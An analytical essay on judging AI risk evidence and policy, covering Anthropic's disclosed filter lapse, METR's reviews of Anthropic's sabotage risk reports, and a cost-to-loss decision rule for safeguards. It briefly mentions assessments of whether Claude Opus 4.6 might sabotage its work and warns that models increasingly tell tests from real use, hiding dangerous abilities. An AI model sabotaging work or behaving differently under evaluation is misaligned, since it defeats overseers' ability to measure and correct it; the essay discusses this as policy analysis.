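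A company's statements are more credible when they embarrass it. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) presented this as more serious than the higher risk rating for misaligned models that most coverage led with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's report moderately encouraging, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An admission is good evidence of the failure it describes, but readers cannot use it to tell what the company left out.

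A reader can also doubt a figure without doubting the honesty of the people who supplied it. Anthropic published its heavy users' own estimates of how much AI helped them, and the median was 2x. *wunan's shortform* rejected these estimates because METR's first developer trial had shown that people overestimate such gains. That is a good reason to discount even a sincere survey, but it does not show that the true gain was small.

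Independent testers can correct for this kind of error and for a developer's choice of tests, scoring and wording. Their reviews can also favor the company. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

Outside reviewers depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, as it had for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But Anthropic's argument about automated research relied on unpublished evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had seen only some of it.

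An independent test is not necessarily more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute had no commercial reason to exaggerate Mythos Preview's abilities, but it tested the model on a simulated network with no defenders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Outside testers face that problem as much as developers do. Independent testing also cannot determine how much risk people should accept.

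### When to act on a probability

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for deciding whether a risk justifies a precaution. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits the underlying model to work from 1952 and 1977. The rule is to act when:

probability of harm > cost of acting / loss prevented

Someone who acts to prevent a loss pays the cost of acting whether or not the loss would have happened. Without action, the average loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when that probability is greater than the cost of acting divided by the size of the loss.

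Suppose two officials both think a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster unless its developer adds safeguards. One thinks the safeguards' downsides are 1% as bad as the loss they would prevent, so he wants them. The other puts the figure at 5%, perhaps because the safeguards would block a lot of useful research, so he opposes them. The same disagreement can arise at higher probabilities. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a 30% chance that an answer is faulty justifies a review that costs 20% of the potential loss, but not one that costs 40%.

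Asking people for both their probability and their ratio helps separate a factual dispute from one about the burden of proof. If the two officials swapped ratios, they would swap decisions, so their dispute is about how much evidence of danger is enough. The ratio can depend on facts, such as how much research the safeguards would block, as well as values, such as how to weigh lost research against lives.

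New evidence could still bring the officials to the same decision. By Bayes' rule, a finding three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise their estimate from 2% to about 6%, and both would want safeguards. If the finding were only 0.4 times as likely, their estimate would fall to about 0.8%, and neither official would want safeguards. Their different ratios lead to different decisions only when the probability is between 1% and 5%.

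The forecasts of epidemic risk, with quartiles of 0.005% and 1% a year, are an example of a factual dispute. Suppose a measure could remove all of that risk at a yearly cost of 0.1% of the damage from an outbreak. People with the high estimates would adopt it and people with the low ones would not, even if they all accepted the same ratio of cost to damage.

The 2024 argument over biology tests was mostly about the burden of proof, because Luca Righetti and Peppin's group agreed that the tests showed little about novices. When tests are uninformative, the decision depends on the developer's default. OpenAI's was to keep o1-preview's Medium rating, and Anthropic's was to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes both approaches. Some risk frameworks require protections when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to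 provide evidence of safety before release.

Many proposals would put the burden of proof on developers because, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains, developers know more about their models than regulators do. This is a good argument for making developers disclose what they know. It is a less convincing argument for making them prove safety when nobody has a test that could demonstrate it, because the demand then amounts to a ban or to permanent safeguards.

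Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, which deliberately makes no policy recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the same dilemma and treats disagreement among experts as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about where AI is heading.

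*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) supports the precautionary side with historical examples. It argues that demanding too much evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, and it cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry. These examples show that such calls can be a delaying tactic. But because both dangers turned out to be real, the examples do not show how often a feared danger proves to be minor.

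Casper and colleagues want regulation to begin by helping people identify and study the risks. The decision rule supports this because testing and reporting requirements usually cost a company much less than restrictions on its model, so a lower probability of harm can justify them. Peppin's group would add that the tests must be rigorous enough to be worth the cost.

Restrictions can also sacrifice large benefits while preventing little harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, warns that rules that are too strict and broad could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. If one country's rules prevented only a tenth of the expected loss, the official whose ratio was 1% would have to raise it to 10%, and a 2% chance of disaster would no longer justify the rules. But the same paper accepts that doing nothing could leave citizens exposed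 to harm with few tools to defend themselves.

The simple rule leaves out the option of waiting for a better test. Waiting is more attractive when a company can add safeguards later, and less so when the harm might come first or when nobody could undo the release, as with a downloadable model.
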